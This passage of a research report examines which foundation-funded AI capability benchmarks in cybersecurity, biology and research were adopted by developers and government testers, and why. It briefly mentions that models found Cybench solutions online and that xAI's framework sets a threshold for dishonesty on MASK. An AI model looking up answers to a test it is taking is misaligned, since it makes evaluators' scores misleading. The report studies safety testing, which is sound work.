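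On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had completed it six and seven times. The number of steps is a finer measure than completion alone because it also separates models that never finish.

The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because nobody defends it, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders included a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access.

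Ranges are expensive for outsiders to copy, and publishing one would reveal the route through it. They can also become too easy. Four other publicly available models had completed this one before Kimi K3 did. A foundation that wanted to fund a harder range would have to build a whole network, probably with a government tester's help, and could not expect many others to use it.

### Classified benchmarks

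On June 2, 2026, the US president ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

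Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold, and if it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

There was a good case for replacing the older tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said his firm had found public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells testing services, so it has an interest in this claim, but Anthropic's results on Cybench support it. The newer tests that Axios described, such as one from Irregular, are designed to measure longer attacks in realistic settings.

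None of this requires the tests to be classified. Secrecy keeps the answers off the internet and avoids giving attackers a list of what works, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a test measures the right thing. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the metrics in its wider testing framework either. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

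The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The extra check would take time, and the government would still make the final decision.

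This would deal with errors better than CAISI's promise to fix its suite in advance, because somebody outside the agency would examine the tasks. It would do less for builders of public benchmarks. The NSA could be running Cybench or BountyBench today, and their builders and funders might never know. In 2024 the US institute published which tasks each model had solved, what it had to repair and where multiple-choice questions had overstated the models' abilities. The 2026 order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to publish anything that a builder could use to improve the next version of a benchmark.

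## Counts and audits across many model reports

The cases so far come from a few unusually detailed documents, mostly by Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may not be typical. Several studies have counted or graded many documents by the same rules, which gives a better idea of how much an ordinary benchmark is used.

### Benchmarks in launch announcements

In the largest count found for this report, Baack and colleagues read the launch announcements of 139 models released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark they came across. The models came from eleven developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks, although 27 of the 139 releases mentioned none.

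Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all called it a test of reasoning.

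To rank the benchmarks, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers by the number of releases that highlighted the benchmark, and took the square root:

score = √(developers × releases)

Suppose one benchmark appears in 25 releases, all from the same company. Its score is √(1 × 25) = 5. Another appears in nine releases from four companies, so its score is √(4 × 9) = 6 and it ranks higher. A plain count of releases would put the first benchmark far ahead just because one company releases a lot of models.

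AIME 2025 ranked first on this measure, GPQA Diamond second and LiveCodeBench third. Humanity's Last Exam ranked ninth and is the only benchmark in the top fifteen linked to a grant or prize from 2023 to 2025 in the funding records. Some of the others may have had support that is missing from those records. For example, Koushik Sen of UC Berkeley co-authored LiveCodeBench and also leads a project with an Open Philanthropy grant for a software engineering benchmark, but the funder has not linked that grant to LiveCodeBench. Baack and colleagues did not record who funded any benchmark, so their data cannot show whether the others had such support.

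One date in the study looks wrong. Baack and colleagues call SWE-bench Verified by far the most adopted benchmark published in 2025, but it came out in August 2024, and Phan and colleagues also cite it as a 2024 release. The mistake does not affect the overall ranking, but it makes the adoption of SWE-bench Verified look faster than it was. Without it, Humanity's Last Exam moves up to first place among the benchmarks that the study dates to 2025. (AIME 2025 ranks higher than both overall, so the study must have given it another date or left it out of this comparison.)

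Benchmark builders outside the AI companies face growing competition from those companies. Industry employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, academia 39.0% and nonprofits 10.1%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%. Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks they had wholly or partly built, just over half of which dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

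The affiliation figures count authors, so a benchmark with a hundred authors counts as much as a hundred single-author benchmarks. They also don't reliably show who funded a benchmark. FrontierMath's builders work at a nonprofit, but OpenAI paid for most of the problems and owns them.

### A base rate for adoption

These counts provide a base rate against which to judge a single benchmark. The last column of the table is a running total of the shares, starting from the bottom.

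| Developers that highlighted the benchmark | Share of the 231 benchmarks | Share with at least this many developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% | 7.3% |

A benchmark used by three developers is in the top quarter of those in the announcements. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' safety tests, which covers one model from each, gives rough counts for some funded benchmarks. Four developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three used parts of LAB-Bench and two used Cybench. Reports on other models show that Amazon and Meta also used Cybench. All three benchmarks were used by more developers than most of those in the announcements.

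CVE-Bench is more typical, since only OpenAI was found to have reported a score on it. But it had a clearer influence on a threshold decision than any of the more widely used benchmarks did.

The comparison somewhat favors the funded safety benchmarks because they have fewer competitors. A safety team looking for a test of dangerous biology has few to choose from, whereas a marketing team can pick from dozens of mathematics tests. Only four of the eight developers named any biology tests, and all four used the virology test.

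Baack and colleagues left out model cards because they wanted to study how companies advertise models to the public. They found no benchmark of bias, potential harm or safety in the announcements. Developers report scores on the virology test and Cybench elsewhere, so anyone who relied on this count alone would probably conclude, wrongly, that developers had ignored both.

Another problem with using the figures as a base rate is that the data include only benchmarks with at least one user, 231 in all. A search found no count of benchmarks released in the same years that never appeared in an announcement, but there are probably a great many. A funded project for which no use was found may therefore be as ordinary as one with a single user, and we should not take it as a sign that the funder chose badly.

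### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Wide use of a benchmark does not show that it is good. In July 2025 FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built LAB-Bench, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Baack and colleagues, the audit found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of these questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the audit.

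The exam came out in January, so about half of the mentions would have followed the audit even if developers had mentioned the exam at a steady rate all year. Developers may also have needed a few months to start using a new test. The audit did not stop developers from using the exam, but the figure does not rule out a smaller effect.

The audit covered only questions in biology, medicine and chemistry, which make up about 18% of the exam. If all the other questions were sound, an error rate of 29% in these subjects would affect about 5% of the exam. A conflict with a published paper also does not prove that the exam's answer is wrong, because the paper may be mistaken. Phan and colleagues, who organised the exam, put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure is well below the audit's 29%, but the overall rate suggests that the problems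 were not confined to those subjects.

In *HLE-Verified*, a later audit of all 2,500 questions, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question and answer. They also had several leading models attempt each question eight times to find those where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. Their own experts made the final decision, and they accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

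Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity in it, and they put questions in the uncertain group when experts disagreed or the team lacked the right specialist. These results therefore do not mean that almost three quarters of the exam was wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

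Some of that gain may come from the method. If reviewers look hardest at questions where models disagree with the official answer, they will find more errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which builds its own models. But an error rate anywhere near the one they found is large enough to hide the few points that often separate the leading models in a launch announcement.

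### What model reports leave out

A score in a model report is useful only if readers can tell how the developer got it. STREAM is a checklist of what developers should disclose about each chemistry or biology benchmark, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

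Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were met only partly, and the remaining seven were not met by any report. The accounts of individual tests met fewer criteria. Anthropic's account of LAB-Bench at least partly met 11 of 23, and OpenAI's account of its version of ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 that applied. Google's report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Some of the missing details would be easy to add because they are in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

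Two of the gaps affect how we should read results on the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one answer, which looks like no progress. When SecureBio tested both models in its harder select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This shows that an easier version of a test can hide an improvement. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about this, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format.

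Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This casts some doubt on Google's conclusion that the model was below even its alert threshold. The comparison is unfair on the virology test, though, because the experts took it in a harder format than the model did.

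None of the three reports included an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or explained what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most for judging adoption, because readers cannot tell whether a benchmark cited in a threshold decision affected that decision. Anthropic came closest to explaining this by publishing cut-offs for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results.

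Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. All three graders had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports. They acknowledge that other people could reasonably grade some items differently, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute examined how seven developers had tried to bring out their models' full abilities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave details. Both had tested versions of their models without the usual safeguards. On hacking competitions, Anthropic reported how often a model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30), and OpenAI reported the same measure for 12 attempts (pass@12). For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI had the model answer 32 times and took the most common answer.

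Google DeepMind and Meta gave no such details, and the institute found no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). By the time of its later comparison, xAI had published results on several biology and cyber benchmarks for Grok 4, so a grade like this can be out of date within months.

### Newer counts that include model cards

A search found no study of safety chapters comparable to Baack and colleagues' study of announcements. The newer counts that include model cards measure other things. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. The study searched the cards for safety-related keywords, which don't show whether anyone ran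 a test or which test they ran.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a database of benchmark results from 35 developers, with the number of models and benchmarks for each. A researcher could use such a database to calculate a base rate for safety benchmarks if it covered the safety chapters of model reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses overseas adoption of benchmarks and datasets as an indicator, with foreign model and system cards as the suggested source. Those cards are a sensible source, but they would miss tests that developers or governments run in private.

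### Grades for safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

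The criteria closest to benchmarks concern how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level. The median score in this area was 17%, and the combined framework would have scored 39%, its lowest score in the four areas. Companies could improve their governance rules a good deal by copying each other, but could improve their thresholds much less this way.

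These grades are for written commitments and do not measure how good a commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company can also act more cautiously than its framework requires, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Low grades are unsurprising when such a young field is graded against the standards of nuclear power.

Companies also revise their frameworks, and readers may not notice. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For 64% of material changes to commitments, the company's changelog or announcement did not clearly identify the change, and for 30% it did not mention the change even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and companies were less likely to announce these changes clearly than changes that strengthened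 a commitment.

The three-quarters figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision since version 2.2 of its policy, so readers can see every change. Elsewhere, readers have to compare versions line by line to find out whether a developer still promises to run a particular kind of test. Even that can fail, because companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same label or web address.

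## Adopted and unadopted benchmarks compared

The counts above cover only benchmarks with at least one user. Seven other funded projects have no obvious users: three in cybersecurity, three in scientific research and data science, and one on bacterial weapons. Comparing them with the adopted benchmarks gives some idea of what led to adoption. The search for users was less thorough for these seven than for Cybench or BountyBench, so their use is mostly "unknown", which is a weaker finding than "no use found".

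### What the seven projects produced

New York University's grant was for a benchmark of cyber operations. In *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, a funding appeal from around the start of 2026, Leader describes the result as a defensive benchmark with scenarios designed by former US military cyber operators. Three scenarios were online, and a fourth was due that January. Leader reported that the project had met its milestones on time and within budget, but named no developer or government that used the benchmark.

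The appeal was for at least $2.85 million to fund an offensive version with 25 to 40 scenarios, and had raised nothing with 36 days left. The stated reason, that developers lacked data on models' offensive abilities, was overstated, since Anthropic, OpenAI and CAISI were already running several tests of those abilities.

NYU CTF Bench, a set of hacking challenges with a similar name, appears to be a separate project. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) lists ten of NYU CTF Bench's authors, none of whom led the grant, so the benchmark's users should not count as users of the funded work.

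Less is known about the other two cybersecurity projects. UMIACS says Maryland's defensive project lasts two years, but what the team has released is unclear. One search for Straumli's benchmark returned only Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, which is too little to draw a conclusion from.

The Center for Open Science project produced ReplicatorBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Replication tests a finding on new data, whereas reproduction repeats the analysis on the original data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) lists Coefficient Giving's programme as its funder, which confirms the link to the 2023 call. The code and data are public.

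The benchmark covers 39 papers that human teams had already tried to replicate for SCORE, a US defence research programme. The agent receives a paper and one of its claims. It has to extract the important details, find new data on the web, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim holds up. It can earn partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints.

GPT-5 did best of the four models tested, agreeing with the human team's verdict on 30 of the 39 papers. Guessing would get about half right, because 20 claims had replicated and 19 had not. Finding the data was much harder, and for the 19 papers with replication data on the web, GPT-5 found all the necessary sources only three times.

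Scoring may be an obstacle for outside testers, because another AI model marks the checkpoints and the marks depend on which model is used. OpenAI's o3 scored 84 out of 100 for planning when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 54 when GPT-5 was. The human baseline also covers only the first stage, extracting information, in which people scored 71 and GPT-5 scored 64.

Cambridge's grant was for a data science benchmark, but two searches found only a survey of existing ones, *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025). The survey acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy without naming the grant. It found that most benchmarks concentrate on well-defined tasks such as cleaning data or building a predictive model, while few cover managing data, exploring it without a set goal, or working out what a client needs. The survey could be groundwork for a benchmark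 that fills these gaps. The two-year grant dates from July 2024, so any such benchmark may be very recent.

Matthew Kenney of the Algorithmic Research Group released *ML Research Benchmark* (Kenney, 2024), which tests AI agents on seven AI research tasks from competitions at machine learning conferences. One task is to train a language model on about 10 million words, and another is to compress a model to fit a device with little memory. Agents had up to 24 hours and one graphics processor per task, with no starter code. Those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could produce basic results but struggled to improve on them. The code is public. Kenney and the group both received grants for this kind of work, but it is unconfirmed whether the grants funded this benchmark, and the group's larger award came only about two months before the release.

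The seventh project is the bacterial benchmark that the AI Safety Fund supported. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, December 2025) reports a trial of the benchmark's 1,010 prompts on one open model, which is not named because it refused so few of them. The prompts need long written answers, which software cannot mark, so fifteen experts rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger and how likely a user would be to accept them.

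The answers were fairly accurate, averaging 7.3 out of 10, but often incomplete, averaging 4.8 for completeness. Only 10% passed the lower cut-off for danger, accuracy and completeness together, and 1% passed the higher one. Ackerman and colleagues gave the model an overall grade of B+ by the stricter standard.

That grade may be too high. One of its three components is the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The paper reports this share as 48% overall but at least 76% in each of nine categories. An overall share cannot be lower than the lowest category share, so at least one of the two sets of figures must be wrong.

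### Comparisons within a field

Zhang and colleagues released Cybench on August 19, 2024, and the US institute was running it about two months later. The New York University team wrote its own scenarios and had three online about sixteen months after Cybench's release. Its work was also less useful to safety teams because it tested defence. The cyber thresholds in safety frameworks describe attacks, so a defence score does little to show whether a model has crossed one. The Maryland project has the same problem.

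BountyBench is a better comparison because it shares several builders, a university and a funder with Cybench, and most of its tasks involve finding or exploiting flaws. No use of it was found, so a well-known team and a subject developers care about were not enough to get it adopted. It came out nine months after Cybench, when developers already had cyber tests in place, and it was more complicated to run, with many real systems and three separate scores.

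But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because CyberGym came out within weeks of BountyBench and both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it. CyberGym's tasks are all of one kind and produce a single score, which may have made it easier to use in a model report.

In biology, the AI Safety Fund paid for both the virology test and the bacterial benchmark. The virology test was available first, while the bacterial prompts were still awaiting a hazard review, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. When the bacterial trial's results came out, Anthropic had been using the virology test for at least seven months.

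The tests also differ greatly in the cost of marking. Software can mark the virology test, but experts marked the answers in the bacterial trial. Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 answers, so testing one model took between 3,000 and 6,000 expert ratings. A developer comparing several versions of a model before launch would have to pay experts to mark each version's answers.

Ackerman and colleagues have a reasonable case for using expert marking despite the effort it takes. Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model knows the right answer, and often leave out the parts of an attack that have nothing to do with biology. Expert marking also takes far fewer resources than red teaming. In some ways their benchmark is closer than the virology test to what biological thresholds describe. The virology test was easier to run and its builder worked directly with developers, so we can't tell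 from this pair which advantage mattered more.

LAB-Bench tests research skills in biology and ReplicatorBench tests them in social science. Safety frameworks have thresholds for biological weapons but none for social science. LAB-Bench also came out four months after FutureHouse's award, while ReplicatorBench took nineteen months. Testers in late 2024 could choose LAB-Bench but not ReplicatorBench, which had not yet been released.

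The apparent lack of use of Kenney's benchmark is harder to explain this way, because it came out early and several frameworks include automated AI research as a threshold. METR's RE-Bench, a similar set of tasks, came out only a month later, and Google DeepMind used most of it. RE-Bench had a detailed human baseline, and METR already tested models for developers. Either could explain the difference in adoption, if Kenney's benchmark really has no users.

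### The cases side by side

The table includes the funded benchmarks with a known release. It also includes Kenney's benchmark, although its link to a grant is unconfirmed. A dash means the information was not established. The table omits the Maryland, Straumli and Cambridge projects because no benchmark from them has been identified.

| Benchmark | Released | Highest adoption found | Room to improve at release | Human baseline | Free to download | Fits a capability threshold | Held-out items | Builder runs or updates it |
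|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | July 2024 | Government test | In some parts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Successor in 2026 |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Government test | Yes | Solve times | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Government test | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | Government test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Updates it |
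| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | Threshold decision | Yes | Yes | On request | Yes | Access restricted | Both |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Score reported by its sponsor | Yes | Added later | No | No | Yes | Both |
| BountyBench | May 2025 | None found | In some parts | No | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| New York University's defensive benchmark | By January 2026 | Unknown | – | – | Viewable online | No | – | – |
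| Bacterial benchmark | December 2025 (trial results) | Unknown | Yes | No | – | Yes | No answer key | User guide |
| ReplicatorBench | February 2026 | Unknown | Yes | First stage only | Yes | No | – | – |
| ML Research Benchmark | October 2024 | Unknown | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

No single feature separates the adopted benchmarks from the rest, but some fit the pattern better than others.

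**Release date** best matches the pattern of adoption. All five benchmarks that reached the top two levels came out between July 2024 and April 2025, when developers and governments were assembling their first sets of tests. LAB-Bench was first used within about three months of release, Cybench within two, the virology test within one and CVE-Bench within six. BountyBench has been out for a year and a half, so lack of time is unlikely to explain its low uptake. Kenney's benchmark is the main exception among the early releases, and CyberGym came out later but was still used.

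An early release matters partly because models eventually solve most of the problems in older tests. InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking problems, was released in August 2023. By December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) had reported a score of 95% on it with simple methods, compared with 29% and 40% in earlier studies, and had called for harder tests. Cybench was already available.

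**Room to improve** was close to a requirement, but it does little to explain why testers chose one benchmark over another. Almost every benchmark in the table was hard when it came out, including ReplicatorBench and BountyBench's flaw-finding tasks. LAB-Bench is a partial exception, since models soon matched experts on parts of it. Room to improve better explains when testers stop using a benchmark. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes models as saturating many established cyber benchmarks. Irregular has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells harder tests, but Anthropic and CAISI both stopped relying on Cybench as models improved.

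**A human baseline** helped most in biology. The US institute cited the expert scores as a reason for choosing LAB-Bench, and Anthropic used the expert average as its cut-off on the virology test. Without that average, a score of 40% would have been hard to interpret. But CVE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam reached the highest level of adoption without a baseline. A baseline matters less for a hacking test, because breaking into a real application is worrying even if a person could have done it faster.

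**Free code in a shared testing framework** makes a benchmark easier to try. Rodriques's LAB-Bench is available in Inspect, and once users have installed the software, they can run any of the benchmark's eight parts with a single command. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), a risk report that covered WMDP's biology questions, ran all its experiments in Inspect to make them standardised and reproducible.

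Inclusion in a common harness is partly a result of demand, since people move a benchmark into one because they want to use it, as the US institute did with Cybench. The virology test was also adopted without an open download, while ReplicatorBench and Kenney's benchmark have public code but no known users. The adopted tests can all be scored without hiring experts to mark the answers.

**Fit with a threshold** matters most at level 3. The three funded benchmarks most clearly involved in threshold decisions (the virology test, LAB-Bench and CVE-Bench) cover biology or hacking. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are better known, but no developer was found to have used either in such a decision.

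Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework, probably xAI's, that names the virology test, WMDP and Cybench, but the numerical limits they quote from it are for other tests. One limit is that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and another is that it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The developer said it planned to add limits for more benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues also found LAB-Bench named in the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company.

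A good fit did not guarantee that a benchmark would be adopted. Ackerman and colleagues suggested that a developer could use the bacterial benchmark in release decisions by holding back any model whose grade fell to a C. No developer is known to have adopted this rule.

**Held-out items** seem to have had little effect on adoption. Testers used Cybench and CVE-Bench even though all the tasks were public. LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam had private questions, but so did FrontierMath, which fewer safety teams used. Private items keep scores meaningful over time, a benefit that comes after a tester has chosen the benchmark. CAISI learned their value when models found Cybench solutions online.

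**A builder who runs and updates the test** was not necessary for early adoption, since Cybench and LAB-Bench were adopted without a comparable service. The service probably helped SecureBio, which built the virology test, keep its users. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio obtained a research contract from CAISI and joined another contract to supply biology tests to the EU AI Office. It also gave developers lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data.

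Reflection AI's November 2026 report shows how using one test can lead a developer to use others from the same supplier. The company used four SecureBio knowledge tests and also SecureBio's BioTIER, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* had already reported results for 52 models from ten developers, so a new company could compare its own model with them. BioTIER does not measure capability, so its use does not count as adoption here.

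### What the 2023 call asked for

The benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call that best matched its criteria were not the most widely used. Open Philanthropy wanted agents to do realistic, consequential work, with scores that rose gradually. ReplicatorBench comes close to this. Its tasks are real research work that requires an agent to use the web and run code, and it gives partial credit at every stage. LAB-Bench, which is more widely used, consists mostly of multiple-choice questions. Its hardest questions take a biologist ten minutes or more, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take a few hours.

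The call excluded tests of a model that only answers questions, but a footnote allowed tasks that a model alone could in principle do, as long as the project tested them on an agent. This exception may explain why LAB-Bench was funded, since it was meant for agents as well as models. The two-year grant may also have covered more ambitious work that came later.

Cybench matched the criteria better. It tests agents, its harder tasks took human teams hours to solve, and its subtasks allow partial credit. It is weaker on realism because its tasks are competition puzzles.

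Both benchmarks were fairly cheap to run, and a program could score them. LAB-Bench also had thousands of questions, which makes its scores less noisy. Open Philanthropy expected these advantages to conflict with realistic tasks, and chose realism. That was sensible for a funder trying to predict when AI would transform jobs, but a safety team with a few weeks before a launch has different needs.

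CVE-Bench uses real software flaws and still reached the top level, so the two cases do not show that realism prevents adoption. A program can check whether an attack worked, so hacking benchmarks can often combine realism with automatic scoring. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer properly may require a laboratory.

The 2025 call's preference for common software should make adoption easier, but its harder tasks will probably cost more to run.

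### How users say they choose

Developers and government testers rarely explain why they rejected a benchmark, so most of the evidence comes from which ones they chose. They have occasionally given reasons for choosing one. For example, Anthropic said Cybench allowed comparison with other companies, and the US institute said LAB-Bench had practical tasks with an expert baseline.

Researchers give similar reasons. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) discusses the bacterial benchmark's framework at some length and calls it an important step towards more realistic tests, but used WMDP for its own comparison as the "most standard point of reference". *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026) chose Cybench and three other hacking benchmarks because they were widely used and covered a range of settings.

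Each new score gives the next user something to compare with, so a benchmark that gets an early lead can keep it even after better ones appear. This makes it harder to learn from the successful cases, because a small advantage in 2024, such as coming out two months before a government test, could have grown into a large one.

Benchmark builders put more emphasis on what a test measures. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on an agent benchmark from SecureBio, recommends giving models tools and choosing tasks that match steps on a path to serious harm. It also recommends human baselines and quick scoring, since manual marking is slow. These principles combine the realism Open Philanthropy wanted with the convenience users seem to need.

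Some users accept a test they cannot inspect if they trust the company behind it. Irregular keeps the tasks in *CyScenarioBench* private, but OpenAI used the benchmark to test GPT-5.3-Codex. A new academic group would find it much harder than an established company to persuade a developer to rely on a secret test.

### Whether the grants caused adoption

A grant can help create a benchmark without causing anyone to use it. To show that the money caused adoption, we would need to know what the same team would have done without it. A large effect is doubtful for Cybench, because its team probably did most of the work before the recorded award. FutureHouse also released LAB-Bench so soon after its award that it may have started the work earlier, perhaps expecting the money.

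Benchmarks with no identified grant were also widely used. WMDP became common in biology reports and GPQA in launch announcements, and Google DeepMind used RE-Bench in its safety tests. *AgentCyberRange* notes that Dawn Song is one of CyberGym's authors. Her group received the largest known benchmark grant from the 2025 call, but the award came in June 2025, the month CyberGym was released, so it can hardly have paid for the benchmark. Foundations look for teams that are likely to do well, and those teams' benchmarks might have been used even without a grant.

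The strength of the team doesn't fully explain which benchmarks were adopted, as BountyBench shows. Grants can also pay for things that make adoption more likely. The virology test, for example, needed time from dozens of specialists, which a university group could not easily get for free. The case that grants led to adoption is therefore strongest in biology, where expert time is expensive and Anthropic based its cut-off on the experts' scores. Even there, the companies behind the AI Safety Fund were looking for such a test and might have paid SecureBio directly.

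Undisclosed use also complicates the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biology results, because publishing some details could help an attacker. A developer could therefore be using the bacterial benchmark and have good reasons not to mention it. Secrecy is a much less likely explanation for the lack of reported use of ReplicatorBench or a data science test, since neither subject is especially dangerous.

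There are also far too few cases for statistics. The table has eleven benchmarks and seven possible explanations, and several of the explanations overlap. For example, the early benchmarks were also mostly cheap to run. BountyBench is the only benchmark with a confirmed grant for which a search of model reports found no use, and that search covered just four reports from two companies. Almost any feature BountyBench lacks could therefore appear to explain why other benchmarks were adopted. A better study would take every benchmark from the 2023 call, fix the list of documents in advance and search them all for each benchmark's current and former names. It would also need to ask developers which benchmarks they had considered and rejected.

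### Whether a benchmark without users has failed

Open Philanthropy wanted scores on the benchmarks from its 2023 call to help sceptical and worried experts agree about what AI would soon be able to do. It mentioned preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds, but did not promise that developers would use the benchmarks. A benchmark could help experts agree without appearing in a model report. TheAgentCompany may do this through Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, although the benchmark's link to a grant is unconfirmed.

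Research can also be useful on its own. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents could run an analysis much more reliably than they could find the data for it. This matters for forecasts of when AI will automate research, since a test that supplies the data would make agents look more capable than they are. Testini and colleagues showed where data science tests were missing, which could stop other funders from paying for another test of data cleaning.

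Old benchmarks can also have new uses. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Cybench, months after Anthropic had declared the benchmark saturated. The paper studies how agents solve the challenges, and tasks that models usually pass may be more helpful for this than tasks they always fail.

These uses justify some of the projects, but the benchmarks still need users. A forecast needs scores from many models over several years, so someone has to keep running the tests. The ReplicatorBench paper has results for four models, all from OpenAI, and the newest model dates from August 2025. Unless others test newer models, the results will soon be too old to help experts agree about current AI. Open Philanthropy could have reduced this risk by setting aside part of each grant for testing new models after publication.

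The case for waiting before judging a project is strongest for those that finished most recently. ReplicatorBench is less than a year old, and Cambridge's two-year grant period ended only in mid-2026. Straumli's grant is harder to judge because there is no public result for other researchers to use or criticise. A short public report at the end of each grant, with the benchmark's name and location, would take little work and would show which projects were unfinished and which had produced something nobody adopted.
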